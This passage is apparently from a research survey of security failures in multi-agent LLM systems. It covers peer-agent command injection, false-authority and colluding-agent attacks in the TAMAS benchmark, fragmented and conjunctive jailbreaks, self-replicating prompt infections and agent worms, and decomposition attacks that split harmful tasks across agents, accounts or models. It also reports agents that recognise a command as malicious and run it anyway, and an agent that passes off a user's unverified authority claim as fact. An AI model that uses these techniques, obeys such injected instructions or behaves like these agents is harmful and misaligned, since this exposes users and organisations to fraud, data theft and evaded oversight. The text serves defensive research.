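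The original version also reported that direct injection was the least effective route and peer requests the most effective. The current results only partly support this ranking. Direct injection now does better than poisoned retrieval, and over all attempts it trails peer requests by only about 7 percentage points.

Even that lead depends on the wording. One of the two messages presses the agent to act immediately, without asking for confirmation. With this message, the command succeeded in 33 of 54 attempts when it came from the user and in 49 of 54 when it came through a peer. The other message tells the agent to disregard what it knows and run the command before answering any question. With that message, direct injection did better, with 47 successes to 39 for peer requests.

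Results for some individual models are better evidence that models treat requests from peers differently from requests from other sources. Llama 4 never ran the command when the request came from a user or a document, but ran it on four of the six prompts when it came from a peer. Gemini 2.5 Pro never ran it for a document and ran it on five prompts for a peer. Claude Sonnet 4 ran it once for a user, once for a document and four times for a peer.

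Lupinacci and colleagues argue that their design leaves trust between agents as the only possible explanation for such differences. This seems too strong. In their published example, the agent with the terminal receives only the command, without the pressure and odd wording that surrounded it in the document. It also has different standing instructions, which tell it that other agents will call it to complete specific operations. It may therefore comply because the request looks cleaner, or because its developer told it to serve other agents.

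The researchers also tested three of the models with narrower tools in place of the terminal. The first tool only checked whether a network address responded. Direct injection and poisoned retrieval still succeeded by attaching a command to the address, but the peer attack failed on all three models because the called agent extracted the address and ignored the rest. When the researchers switched to a file-search program that has an option for running other programs, the peer attack again worked on all three.

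Lupinacci and colleagues call the underlying flaw "capability implies permission", meaning that agents carry out a harmful command simply because they have a tool that can execute it. If they are right, the choice of tools matters a great deal. A payment agent that can send any sum to any account is in a similar position to the agent with the terminal. One that can only pay invoices matching an approved order could do much less damage, however readily it accepts requests.

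### False authority and colluding agents in TAMAS

*TAMAS* covers a wider range of attacks. The benchmark has 300 adversarial cases, with ten for each of six attack types in each of five domains: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each domain has a team of four agents. The legal team, for example, has agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. The agents have 211 simulated tools in total, some of them harmful, such as one that deletes quiz records. The benchmark also includes 100 harmless tasks to measure whether a system does useful work when nobody attacks it.

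The researchers ran ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 32B, and connected the agents in three ways: an orchestrator planned and assigned the work, the agents took turns in a fixed order, or each agent chose which one to hand the task to next. The table gives the success rates for each arrangement in the AutoGen framework, averaged over the ten models.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Orchestrator | Fixed order | Handoffs |
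|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Adds a malicious instruction to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| "Impersonation" | Makes a false claim of authority in the user's request | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Places an instruction in a tool's result | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Byzantine agent | Makes one agent return false or useless output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Contradicting agents | Makes two agents with similar functions contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
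| Colluding agents | Gives two agents a shared malicious goal | 4% | 13% | 3% |

Success means different things in different rows. For the two kinds of injection, an attack succeeds when an agent uses the attacker's tool, while a Byzantine agent can succeed just by making the task fail. GPT-4o judged some of the outcomes. When the researchers labelled 140 logs by hand, its agreement with their labels (measured by the F1 score) ranged from 75% for contradicting agents to 100% for both kinds of injection.

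The term "impersonation" is also misleading here, because the attacker is the user, not a false agent. The user adds a phrase saying that the request comes from an administrator or some other authority. In the purchasing system, for example, an employee without signing rights could type that the finance director has approved an order. Verifying every agent's identity would not stop this, because the false claim is about a person.

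*TAMAS* suggests that this attack works largely because agents prioritize instructions from people who appear to have authority. That is plausible, but the benchmark does not include the same requests without the claim of authority, so it is unclear how many would have succeeded anyway. Direct injection, which needs no such claim, worked about as well when an orchestrator directed the agents and when they acted in a fixed order.

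In one published example, a user who claimed to be the senior editor told the news system to distribute political stories without checking the facts. The manager agent, running on Qwen3 32B, noted that this risked spreading misinformation during an election. It then told the distribution agent that the senior editor had authorised skipping the check, and the distribution agent began posting. Because the manager had presented the user's unverified claim as fact, the distribution agent had less reason to doubt it than the manager did.

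In this example, however, the manager's reasoning describes distributing unverified news as the expected outcome of the task, which suggests that the test software may have told the agent what result to produce. The example illustrates how a claim can gain credibility as agents pass it on, but it is poor evidence of how often this would happen in a real newsroom.

Colluding agents succeeded much less often. An attack counted as successful only if both agents used their harmful tools, which happened in 0% to 24% of cases across models and arrangements, including two in the CrewAI framework. At least one agent did so in 10% to 48% of cases, so the low success rates understate the harm these agents could do. The 0% to 24% range leaves out one result that seems to contain an error. For Llama 3.1 8B in the fixed order, the reported success rate is 34%, but the rate at which at least one agent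 used its harmful tool is only 20%.

With the orchestrator, the researchers recorded no refusals in any colluding-agent case for any of the ten models. They classified the unsuccessful runs as attempts that went ahead without a refusal and then failed, for example because the agents did not coordinate, so the low rates do not show that the systems resisted.

The researchers built this distinction into their safety score. Let *A*₁ be the percentage of cases in which the system refuses immediately, *A*₂ the percentage in which it starts and then refuses, *A*₃ the percentage in which it tries and fails, and *A*₄ the percentage in which the attack succeeds. The score for each attack is

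*A*₁ + ½*A*₂ − ½*A*₃ − *A*₄,

which they rescale to run from 0 to 100. They average this over the attacks to get *S*, and combine it with *P*, the system's score on harmless tasks:

effective robustness = 2*SP* / (*S* + *P*).

GPT-4o with AutoGen's orchestrator had *S* = 36.5 and *P* = 79, for a robustness of about 50. Penalising failed attempts is reasonable, since a system that fails to delete records only because its agents coordinated badly may delete them next time. But it means a low safety score does not necessarily indicate that many attacks succeeded.

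### Is this only prompt injection?

A harmful request from a peer could be seen as ordinary prompt injection with one more step. In the peer tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, the malicious text came from a document, as in any indirect injection, and one agent passed the command to another. If the extra step makes no difference, a good defence against injected text would solve the problem, and the additional terminology would be unnecessary.

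Passing a command through a peer agent changes how often models run it, even though most of these attacks would probably start with indirect injection, which Microsoft's testers found the most reliable way in. Nine of the 18 models ran the command on no more than three of the six prompts when it came from a document. All nine ran it more often when it came through a peer, and their combined total rose from 11 of 54 attempts to 42. Five other models ran it slightly less often through a peer, but all five had run it on every prompt from a document, so their rates could not rise.

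The additional step can also stop an attack. In the test with the network tool, the called agent kept the address but dropped the malicious command. Both results may occur because an agent passes on only what the next agent appears to need. This can remove the signs that would have alerted the next agent, or the attack itself.

Some harmful requests don't involve text injected into a document. The fraudster might add a malicious agent to the purchasing system, or a dishonest employee might invent the finance director's approval. A filter on web pages and emails would miss both. A strict check on who may order payments, however, would have stopped the $4,000 deposit even though the injection of the research agent had succeeded. A company with only one of these defences would remain exposed to the cases that the other covers.

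### What might explain the deference?

Neither study examined the models' training or varied the possible causes one at a time, so the explanations below are partly conjecture.

One possible reason is that developers train models to be helpful, which mostly means doing what a request asks. Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that safety training mainly addresses requests from people and neglects requests from other agents, though they did not examine any training data. In about one in seven of the successful direct injections in their study, the model identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway, which suggests that failure to notice the danger is not the whole problem. *TAMAS* reports a similar case, in which an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them. A strong tendency to complete tasks would fit these cases. But the commands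 in the direct injections came from users, so this tendency would better explain why models comply in general than why some comply more with other agents.

Message formats may account for some of that difference. A chat model usually receives its input in labelled parts, such as the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and tool results. Many formats have no separate label for other agents, so the software may present a peer's message as if the user had written it. Developers generally want a model to follow the user's instructions and to treat instructions in retrieved documents with suspicion. A command from a document that reaches the next agent under the user's label would therefore carry more authority than it did in the document. This fits the results for the nine models that resisted commands in documents better than commands from peers, but Lupinacci and colleagues did not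 test the labels separately.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a model's deference to other agents depends partly on the software around it. In *TAMAS*, false claims of authority succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B in 84% to 94% of cases under AutoGen's three arrangements, but in only 6% and 24% under CrewAI's two. For GPT-4o, the rates were 78% to 92% under AutoGen and 64% and 46% under CrewAI. *TAMAS* attributes CrewAI's better safety scores to the way it assigns tasks to agents in advance. The two frameworks also differ in other ways, so these results do not isolate the effect of message formats.

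A simpler explanation is missing provenance, which means the agent has no record of where a request came from. If the payment agent receives only "pay this supplier $4,000", the message may be identical whether an employee or a fraudster started the chain, and even a very cautious model couldn't tell the two apart from the text alone. Missing provenance also makes silent agent substitution possible. However, it explains an ordinary-looking payment better than it explains the malware, since a command to install a hidden program should look suspicious whoever sends it.

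Finally, developers ask for some of this deference. An agent built to carry out other agents' requests would be of little use if it questioned all of them, and the called agent in the malware test was instructed to carry them out. The deference has limits, though. A malicious agent in *TAMAS* that relied only on persuasive language never succeeded.

A better experiment could separate some of these explanations by giving one agent the same bare command under the same standing instructions, and varying only the sender's label and the record of where the command originated. If changing the label changed the success rate, that would point towards message formats or training. If the agent refused once it could see that the command came from an unknown website, missing provenance would be the more likely cause.

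## How can a jailbreak form across the agents of one system?

In a multi-agent jailbreak, the forbidden instruction may exist only once an agent puts ordinary-looking pieces together. The jailbreak can therefore happen without any message like the compromised research agent's request for a $4,000 deposit, which that agent had no right to make.

Suppose a fraudster sends the purchasing system several harmless-looking documents. The mail agent reads one and notes that a supplier has new bank details. The research agent reads another and notes that the supplier holds its prices only for customers who pay the same day. A third document leads an agent to save a note in shared memory that repeat orders do not need a new compliance check. The orchestrator reads all three notes and tells the payment agent to send the money to the new account today without a compliance check. The company's rules forbid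 this combination, but any one of the notes could appear in normal work. None of these agents has a malicious goal, unlike the colluding agents in *TAMAS*.

### Why a check on each message can fail

Let *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ be the messages, and let *F* be a filter, with *F*(*m*) = 1 if it blocks a message and 0 if it clears it. Let *g* be whatever the system does to join the messages, such as summarising them or acting on them, and let *B* be the set of forbidden results. The jailbreak gets through when

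*F*(*m*₁) = *F*(*m*₂) = … = *F*(*m*ₙ) = 0, but *g*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ) ∈ *B*.

These two conditions don't conflict, because the filter examines one message at a time while the rule applies to what *g* produces. A stricter filter won't necessarily help. If every fragment also appears in legitimate work, a filter that sees only the fragment must treat both uses the same way, so it can block the attack only by also blocking some legitimate work.

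Suppose a filter catches a complete jailbreak text 95% of the time but catches each of three fragments only 5% of the time. If the catches are independent, the chance of catching at least one fragment is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143, or about 14%. Without independence, the chance could be as low as 5% (if the filter catches either all three fragments or none) or as high as 15% (if it never catches two fragments in one attempt). If the filter also flags 5% of ordinary messages by mistake, also independently, it will interrupt about 14% of harmless three-message jobs, so an alarm won't help show whether an attack is under way.

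If the filter reads the joined text at the last agent's input, it catches the attack 95% of the time, or 95.7% if the earlier checks stay in place and all the catches are independent. In the scenario from Microsoft's taxonomy, where the next-to-last agent outputs a complete jailbreak text, the developer would have to scan a message between two of the system's own agents as untrusted input.

This works only if the filter sees everything that the last agent combines. If one fragment arrives in a message, another in shared memory and a third in a tool's result, a filter that checks only messages will miss the attack. The forbidden result may also be an action, such as a payment, that looks suspicious only to someone who knows the company's rules.

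The system itself may create the fragments when it divides up the work, so an attacker need not supply them. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes how this division turns an unsafe goal into steps that each look plausible. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) gave 14 routine-sounding office requests to an orchestrator running on a small OpenAI model. One request was for a live feed of customer account data that board members could view on their personal devices. The orchestrator planned to extract the records, reformat them and publish them with automatic updates. Each step is routine, but together they send personal data to an outside service without the approval company policy requires.

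A second model then judged the plans against the policy. It objected in all 14 scenarios when it read the whole plan, but in only one when it read one subtask at a time. This is good evidence for the gap, since the judge was the same in both cases.

The headline results are weaker. Ahad and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in 71% of scenarios and that their defence detected every successful attack. The defence combines a verifier, a second model that reads the whole plan, with fixed rules that trace where data goes. But a plan counted as a successful attack only if the verifier had flagged it. All 14 plans met the other conditions and the verifier flagged 10 of them, which gives the 71%. If the policy judge was right about all 14, the verifier missed four. The data-flow rules did not affect what counted as a successful attack, and they flagged nine of the ten, which is better evidence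 that a check on the whole plan can work.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of check on a live calendar assistant, a single agent whose permitted actions could together disclose more than the user had agreed to. Running on Qwen3-30B without a guard, the assistant disclosed too much in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the assistant's stated purpose reduced this to 20 of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a guard that kept a running total of what had been disclosed, the assistant never disclosed too much, and the guard blocked none of 120 harmless runs. But the researchers had specified what the guard should count and where the limit was, which a developer may not know in advance. Another model, Gemma 4, never disclosed too much, even without a guard.

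Checking everything in a single run can still miss some violations. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may disclose when someone is free but not why they are busy. Suppose it offers one slot if the calendar contains an ordinary meeting and a different slot if it contains a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable on its own, and the leak is visible only when someone compares the two runs. Nine models judged such runs one step at a time, and eight of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, never objected in 30 trials each. When shown both runs together, eight of the nine flagged the leak every time.

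### Agents that assemble the text

An attacker can also plan the fragments so that they meet at a particular agent. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put a harmless-looking trigger in a user's request and a hidden template in one remote agent, such as an agent that an outside company might supply. The system divides the request and sends each part to some agent. The attack should activate only if the part with the trigger reaches the agent with the template. Its chance of success is therefore roughly

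*P*(the trigger reaches the compromised agent) × *P*(the template then works).

If these probabilities were 60% and 80%, for example, the attack would succeed 48% of the time.

The researchers tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, connecting the agents in a star, a chain or a branching network. Averaged over the three layouts, the attack succeeded in 23% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. When software optimised the placement of the two pieces, the average rose to 60–65%. Common filters such as PromptGuard and Llama Guard detected the optimised attacks much less often than the original ones. However, the optimisation gave the attacker an extra advantage by also adjusting how strongly the trigger drew a request towards the compromised agent, which an attacker might not be able to control in a real system.

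Arif and colleagues also ran the system with each piece alone to test whether the pieces acted only in combination, and they describe activation in these runs as near zero. But in their detailed results, the template alone caused activation in 20% to 50% of runs in some settings after full optimisation, so part of the measured success may not depend on the combination. Activation also meant only that the compromised agent output a marker string, which is little evidence of whether an agent would have carried out a harmful action.

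These control runs matter because a failure in a multi-agent system may not be caused by the links between agents. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish failures that appear only when agents or steps are combined from weaknesses that a single agent has on its own. They also recognise an intermediate case, in which interaction makes an existing weakness more likely or more damaging. A researcher can tell these cases apart by removing the link between the agents and checking whether the failure disappears, shrinks or stays the same.

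Removing the link can also make the system less safe. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent about to act received another agent's message, no message, or a neutral placeholder in the same format. In tasks where the agent needed the message to act safely, receiving it raised safe completion by 74.2 percentage points and reduced violations by 10 points. The tasks were synthetic and consisted of a single action, but the finding plausibly extends to larger systems, where a payment agent cannot act on a compliance agent's objection if it never receives it.

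The component that joins the messages can be ordinary software rather than a language model. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes an attacker who leads an agent to end its output with the word "STOP". The word is harmless as text, but the framework in this scenario treats it as a command to end the whole process, so later agents, perhaps including a reviewer, never run.

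An attacker who wants a particular text or command to form needs some knowledge of how the system handles messages, though this may not be hard to get. Microsoft reports that many of its testers' highest-impact attacks relied on details of a system's design or abilities, which the testers could often learn just by asking the system.

### Instructions that agents copy onward

An attacker can also keep the harmful text in one piece and include an instruction to repeat it. Any agent that follows the instruction then passes the text on, as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine.

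Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, built such a text from four parts: an instruction to abandon the agent's original task, actions for agents with particular roles, a space for collecting data, and the instruction to copy everything to the next agent. Normally, each agent *i* performs its own function *f*ᵢ on what it receives, so that a chain of three agents turns an input *x* into

*f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁(*x*))).

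Once the text has spread, the agents all run the same malicious program *P* instead:

*P*(*P*(*P*(*x*))).

The program can give the agents different jobs. In a data theft, an agent that reads web pages brings in the attacker's text, a database agent adds confidential records to it, and a coding agent sends the records to the attacker. The database agent never reads the web page, so protecting only the agents that deal with outsiders would leave it exposed.

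A filter on each message has a better chance here than against fragments, since every message contains the whole attack. But when the same filter reads nearly the same text at three steps, its misses are unlikely to be independent, and wording that gets through once will probably get through again. If the misses were independent, a filter that missed the text 5% of the time would let it past all three steps only about once in 8,000 attempts.

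The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so their success rates describe older models. The success rate was about 20% lower when each agent saw only part of the message history than when agents saw all of it. With full histories, an agent that ignored the instruction did not necessarily stop it, because later agents could still read the original. With partial histories, one failure to copy the instruction could end the attack. If each of five agents copied it correctly 90% of the time, for example, it would get through all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Instructions without the self-copying part rarely compromised more than two agents when histories were partial.

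In data thefts with full histories, simpler instructions that did not copy themselves did somewhat better than self-copying ones as the number of agents grew, probably because copying gave each agent another task to get wrong. GPT-4o, the stronger model, resisted the attacks less well overall than GPT-3.5. It was more likely to ignore the instructions, but when it followed them, it copied and executed them more accurately.

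Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average and all 50 in the largest after about 10.7. They conclude that the infection spreads more efficiently in larger populations. That may only reflect the pairing, which lets the number of infected agents at most double each turn. At that rate, 10 agents would need four turns and 50 agents only six.

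The spread also depended on memory. An agent could recall only the three memories with the highest combined scores for importance, relevance and recency. GPT-4o normally rated the importance of the infected text at 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after about three turns. When the text also manipulated the rating, it received a 10 and spread through the town.

In the study, putting the sending agent's name before each message, so that agents knew who had written it, reduced successful attacks by only 5%. Marking agents' text with a special symbol still let 76% of attacks through, but using the name and the symbol together stopped them all. Lee and Tiwari wrote these attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might get past these defences.

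*AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on agents that keep files between sessions. The agents' framework loads certain files into their standing instructions at the start of every session. If a message gets an agent to save a malicious instruction in one of these files, the instruction returns in every later session, and the model treats it as authoritative. The agent then passes the instruction on when it posts in channels shared with other agents. If another agent resists, the infected agent can reword the request and try again later.

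*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the idea to a worm that spreads through files between different production frameworks without any human action. It finds that whether a file can carry the infection depends on where its contents appear in the model's input, and that letting an agent read a file can be more dangerous than letting it write one. Conventional integrity rules mainly restrict who can change a file, but an LLM agent may also follow instructions in any file it reads.

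Removing the original message does not undo this kind of infection. Yang and colleagues found that researchers have studied how systems recover from infections much less than how infections spread, especially when infected memories, files or newly created agents remain after the initial attack.

### Context that builds up over a session

In session context contamination, the pieces of an attack arrive at different times. The session's history joins them, and an agent's later decisions depend on that whole history. Suppose the research agent reads a supplier's web page that describes large deposits as normal in the trade, and notes this in the history. Hours later, the same supplier asks for a 90% deposit. The orchestrator checks the history and finds what looks like independent support for the request. When agents share a history, the agent that makes the mistake may not be the one that read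 the page.

Microsoft concludes that detecting this requires analysing behaviour across the full session, and reports that most of the systems its testers attacked could not do so. In 2025, Bryan and colleagues had already named Crescendo, a jailbreak that escalates gradually over several turns, as likely to succeed across several agents.

A person who approves actions one at a time has much the same problem as a filter that reads one message at a time. A purchasing employee might approve a new supplier on Monday, a higher spending limit for it on Wednesday, new bank details on Thursday and a payment on Friday. Each request is reasonable on its own, and the employee may never see them together. Microsoft reports that its testers got past human approval with such chains, in which no single step clearly warranted review but the combined outcome did.

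Microsoft gives no counts for this or its other findings, so it is unclear how often chains of small steps succeeded. Its phrase "very high frequency" covers every way of bypassing human approval, including manipulating whether the agent asked for approval at all. In several tests, an attack went from an outside input to a serious result, such as data theft, with no human involvement after someone started the agent. Defences that track a session's history could check for gradual escalation, but asking for more approvals would not necessarily help if reviewers still saw each request on its own.

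### Refusals in chat and in agents

In all of these attacks, some model eventually has to act on the harmful instruction. How often that model refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat is a poor guide to whether it will refuse as an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that a model's safety training does not reliably carry over once the model has tools, memory and autonomy.

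Kumar and colleagues, whose work the survey cites, reportedly found that GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests in chat but 74% when it operated a web browser. The comparison is dated, since the model is from 2024. More recently, Shahriar and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded 1.6 times as often against coding agents as against the underlying models. This increase is much smaller than the sixfold one for GPT-4o, but the tasks and models differ, so it does not show that the gap has narrowed.

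The reasons for the gap are uncertain. Safety training may contain more conversations than sequences of tool calls, so the model may recognize a request to describe something harmful but not the equivalent series of clicks. In a multi-agent system, the agent carrying out a step may also never receive the request that its model would have refused. Similarly, Shahriar and colleagues note that AI tools for testing computer security get much of their offensive capability from the software around the model, and that the model alone often refuses the same task when asked directly.

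Some recent models resist malicious instructions in simple agent tests. Pandey and colleagues hid an instruction to forward information to the wrong person in a tool's result, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused it in all 10 trials. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. The test also used a single agent and an instruction that was harmful as written, so it does not show how the model would respond if the same instruction reached it in harmless-looking pieces.

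## How can users, accounts or models divide a harmful task?

In a decomposition attack, the attacker can collect answers to harmless-looking requests and combine them outside the system that gave them. Suppose the fraudster setting up the sham supplier asks a chatbot for a website template, typical prices for safety helmets, a standard invoice layout and an explanation of how manufacturers vet new suppliers. Honest small businesses ask for the same things. The fraudster then puts the answers together on their own computer, where the chatbot's provider cannot see how they are used.

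Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, use a strict definition. The service must refuse the task when someone asks for it directly, and the attacker's own model must be unable to complete it alone. That model must be able to split the task into at least two requests, each of which the service should grant if it saw nothing else. No single answer may be enough, but the answers together must be. If *I* is the set of pieces that the task requires and *K* is the set that the attacker has collected, the attack succeeds when

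*I* ⊆ *K*.

This condition does not depend on which account, person or model supplied each piece. The fraudster's questions would probably not meet it, because a search engine could answer them too.

### Sessions, accounts, people and models

One user can spread the parts of a harmful task over many sessions, so that the model starts each session with no memory of the others. The user can also open many accounts or use several models. Alternatively, several people can each obtain one part and combine the answers.

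The evidence for these four cases is uneven. Researchers have tested combinations of models directly. They have also given agents the parts of a task one at a time, with no record of the earlier parts. This second test represents separate sessions well, but separate accounts less well. Sun and colleagues simulated the use of many accounts by replaying saved requests under invented account labels.

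Existing studies include several people acting together only as an assumption. Sun and colleagues use the term "access coalition" for one person or a group that can put all its answers into one store. If three accounts request three pieces, the requests look the same to the service whether the accounts belong to one attacker, three conspirators or three strangers who never combine anything. That justifies using one model for all these cases, but the model leaves out that conspirators have to agree on a plan and trust each other, and that any of them might go to the police. The survey of 116 jailbreak attacks by Mia and colleagues has no class for users acting together.

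### A strong model that refuses and a weak one that complies

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argued early on, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, that testing models one at a time can miss the danger of combining them. They considered an attacker with access to a capable model that refuses harmful tasks and a weaker model that does not. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part, so the attacker can give the first to the capable model and the second to the weaker one. The attacker doesn't need to jailbreak the capable model because its part of the task is harmless.

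In their formal version, the attacker *a* has a set of models *M*, a record τ of earlier prompts and outputs, and a test *r* for whether an output achieves the harmful goal. At turn *n*, the attacker chooses a prompt *x*ₙ and a model *m*ₙ:

*a*(*M*, τ, *r*) = (*x*ₙ, *m*ₙ).

The model returns *o*ₙ = *m*ₙ(*x*ₙ), and the attacker succeeds if *r*(*o*ₙ) = 1. If *M* contains only one model, this is ordinary misuse. Adding a second model helps the attacker only if it has a capability the first lacks or complies with requests the first refuses.

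Jones and colleagues tried this on four tasks. For code with a deliberate security flaw and for explicit images, a person decided how to divide the work. For hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, the weak model proposed related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. The table gives some of the success rates. The single-model columns show the better result from either using a single prompt or dividing the task and giving every part to the same model. DALL-E 3 could not edit images, so its result comes from a single prompt.

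| Task | Weak model | Strong model | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a hidden flaw | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a hidden flaw | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Code with a hidden flaw | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
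| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |

The often-quoted rise from about 3% to 43% is the largest gain for flawed code. Mixtral gained only 6 percentage points from the same partner because it could already do a quarter of the tasks. The combination did better than either model alone in every row of the table. The single-model results also include divided tasks, so dividing the work cannot explain the whole gain.

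Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the code and scripts, which they recognise as a weakness. They labelled the images themselves, without knowing which model had made each one. The results for tweets are much less informative, because GPT-4 also played the people the tweets were meant to influence. Jones and colleagues did not try hard to jailbreak the strong models, and they say a better jailbreak might have beaten the combinations of models on some tasks.

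All these models are now old, but attackers are still likely to have a weak model without safeguards and a strong one with safeguards. According to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), open-weight models have historically trailed the best proprietary models by at least six months, though the gap is closing, and modest additional training can remove the open-weight models' safeguards.

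Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*. A local model split each task, consulted GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Grok-4.3 separately on each part, and combined the answers. To isolate how much the consulted model helped, the researchers counted only tasks that the local model failed alone, the consulted model's released version refused, and its version without safeguards could solve.

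On CyBench, a set of computer security challenges, the local model Gemma 4 31B solved 8 of 14 such tasks with help from GPT-5.5 and 7 of 9 with help from Opus 4.8. The smaller Gemma 4 12B solved 2 of 21 and 4 of 15. These counts exclude tasks the local model could solve alone, so the larger model probably faced harder tasks, and its advantage may be greater than the figures suggest. The samples are small, but the local model seems to need to be fairly capable to divide a task well and use the answers. If so, better open models would make this attack more effective even if proprietary models stayed the same.

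Russinovich and colleagues also scored answers about eight steps of a hypothetical biological attack. Consultation raised the mean score of Gemma 4 31B, the local model, from 62.3 to 83.1 out of 100, so the model reached three-quarters of the final score without help. A score for written answers does not show whether anyone could carry out the steps.

An attacker can also get the strong model's help in advance. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes how an attacker can train an open model on a safeguarded model's answers to harmless questions. The attacker then needs only the open model for the harmful task. The safeguarded model's provider may have logged the harmless questions, but it receives no request when the attacker uses the open model.

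### Agents that see one step at a time

Agents can carry out the steps of a harmful task, not just answer questions about them. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 such tasks. The agents worked in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and a messaging service. Almost half the tasks involved financial crime or tampering with audit records.

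The researchers gave each agent the whole task in one request, then reset the company's systems and gave it the same task in steps, six on average. They cleared the conversation after every step to imitate an attacker who uses a different account each time. The agent could still build on earlier steps because the files and records it had changed remained in place. An attack succeeded only if the agent made every change on a checklist, and refusing any one step counted as refusing the task.

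| Agents | Refused, whole task | Refused, divided task | Attack succeeded, whole task | Attack succeeded, divided task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

When a divided attack failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake. Refusals accounted for only 2.8% to 32.1% of failures. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer divided attacks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the logs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking.

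Checking the steps individually would have missed most of the attacks. Three filter models, shown one step at a time, judged about 97% of the steps harmless. If a filter flags each step independently with 3% probability, it will flag at least one step in about 17% of six-step tasks (1 − 0.97⁶).

The large difference in results between the whole and divided tasks has more than one cause. Dividing the task cleared the conversation between steps and also removed the stated harmful goal. Kothamasu and colleagues compared only these two versions, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. An agent that remembered all six steps might have refused, or it might have carried on because no step stated the aim. The experiment is also an imperfect stand-in for separate accounts at an AI service. All the steps changed the same company's systems, so the company could see them together in its own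 logs even if the AI provider couldn't link the accounts.

### Measuring what the attacker learns

If every answer is permissible, counting forbidden answers will give a harm of zero however much the attacker learns. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring the attacker's gain in information across all the answers instead. Let *q* be a harmful question, *a\** its correct answer, and *h* the collection of questions and answers from the attacker's conversations. Let *p*(*a\**|*q*) be the attacker's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and *p*(*a\**|*h*, *q*) the confidence afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

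IIL = *p*(*a\**|*h*, *q*) × log[*p*(*a\**|*h*, *q*) / *p*(*a\**|*q*)].

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence has grown relative to its starting value. On its own, it would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90%, although only the second leaves the attacker fairly sure of the answer. Multiplying by the final confidence corrects this, giving a leakage of about 0.02 in the first case and 1.98 in the second (using natural logarithms).

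Suppose an attacker faces a question with four options and starts with 25% confidence in the correct one. One harmless answer raises that confidence to 40%, which is a leakage of 0.19. Two more raise it to 90%, bringing the leakage to 1.15. A filter might find nothing wrong with any of the three answers.

Glukhov and colleagues tested decomposition on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, using only questions that a safety filter flagged. A small model sent a larger one a series of subquestions and used the replies to answer the original question. They compared decomposition with PAIR, an automated jailbreak that tries to get the forbidden answer directly. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, mean leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for PAIR. The filter flagged 0.34 messages per attack for decomposition and 1.15 for PAIR. Mean leakage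 was also higher for decomposition in the other three comparisons, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance. The models date from 2024, and choosing the right option takes far less ability than making a weapon.

The same framework gives a limit for many questions. If a provider ensures that no single answer leaks more than ε on average, the expected leakage over *k* questions is at most

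*k*ε + *D*,

where *D* depends on how the answers relate to each other. *D* is zero if the answers are independent of one another given what the attacker already believes. In that case, a provider that wanted to keep total leakage below 0.5 over 50 questions would have to keep each answer below 0.01.

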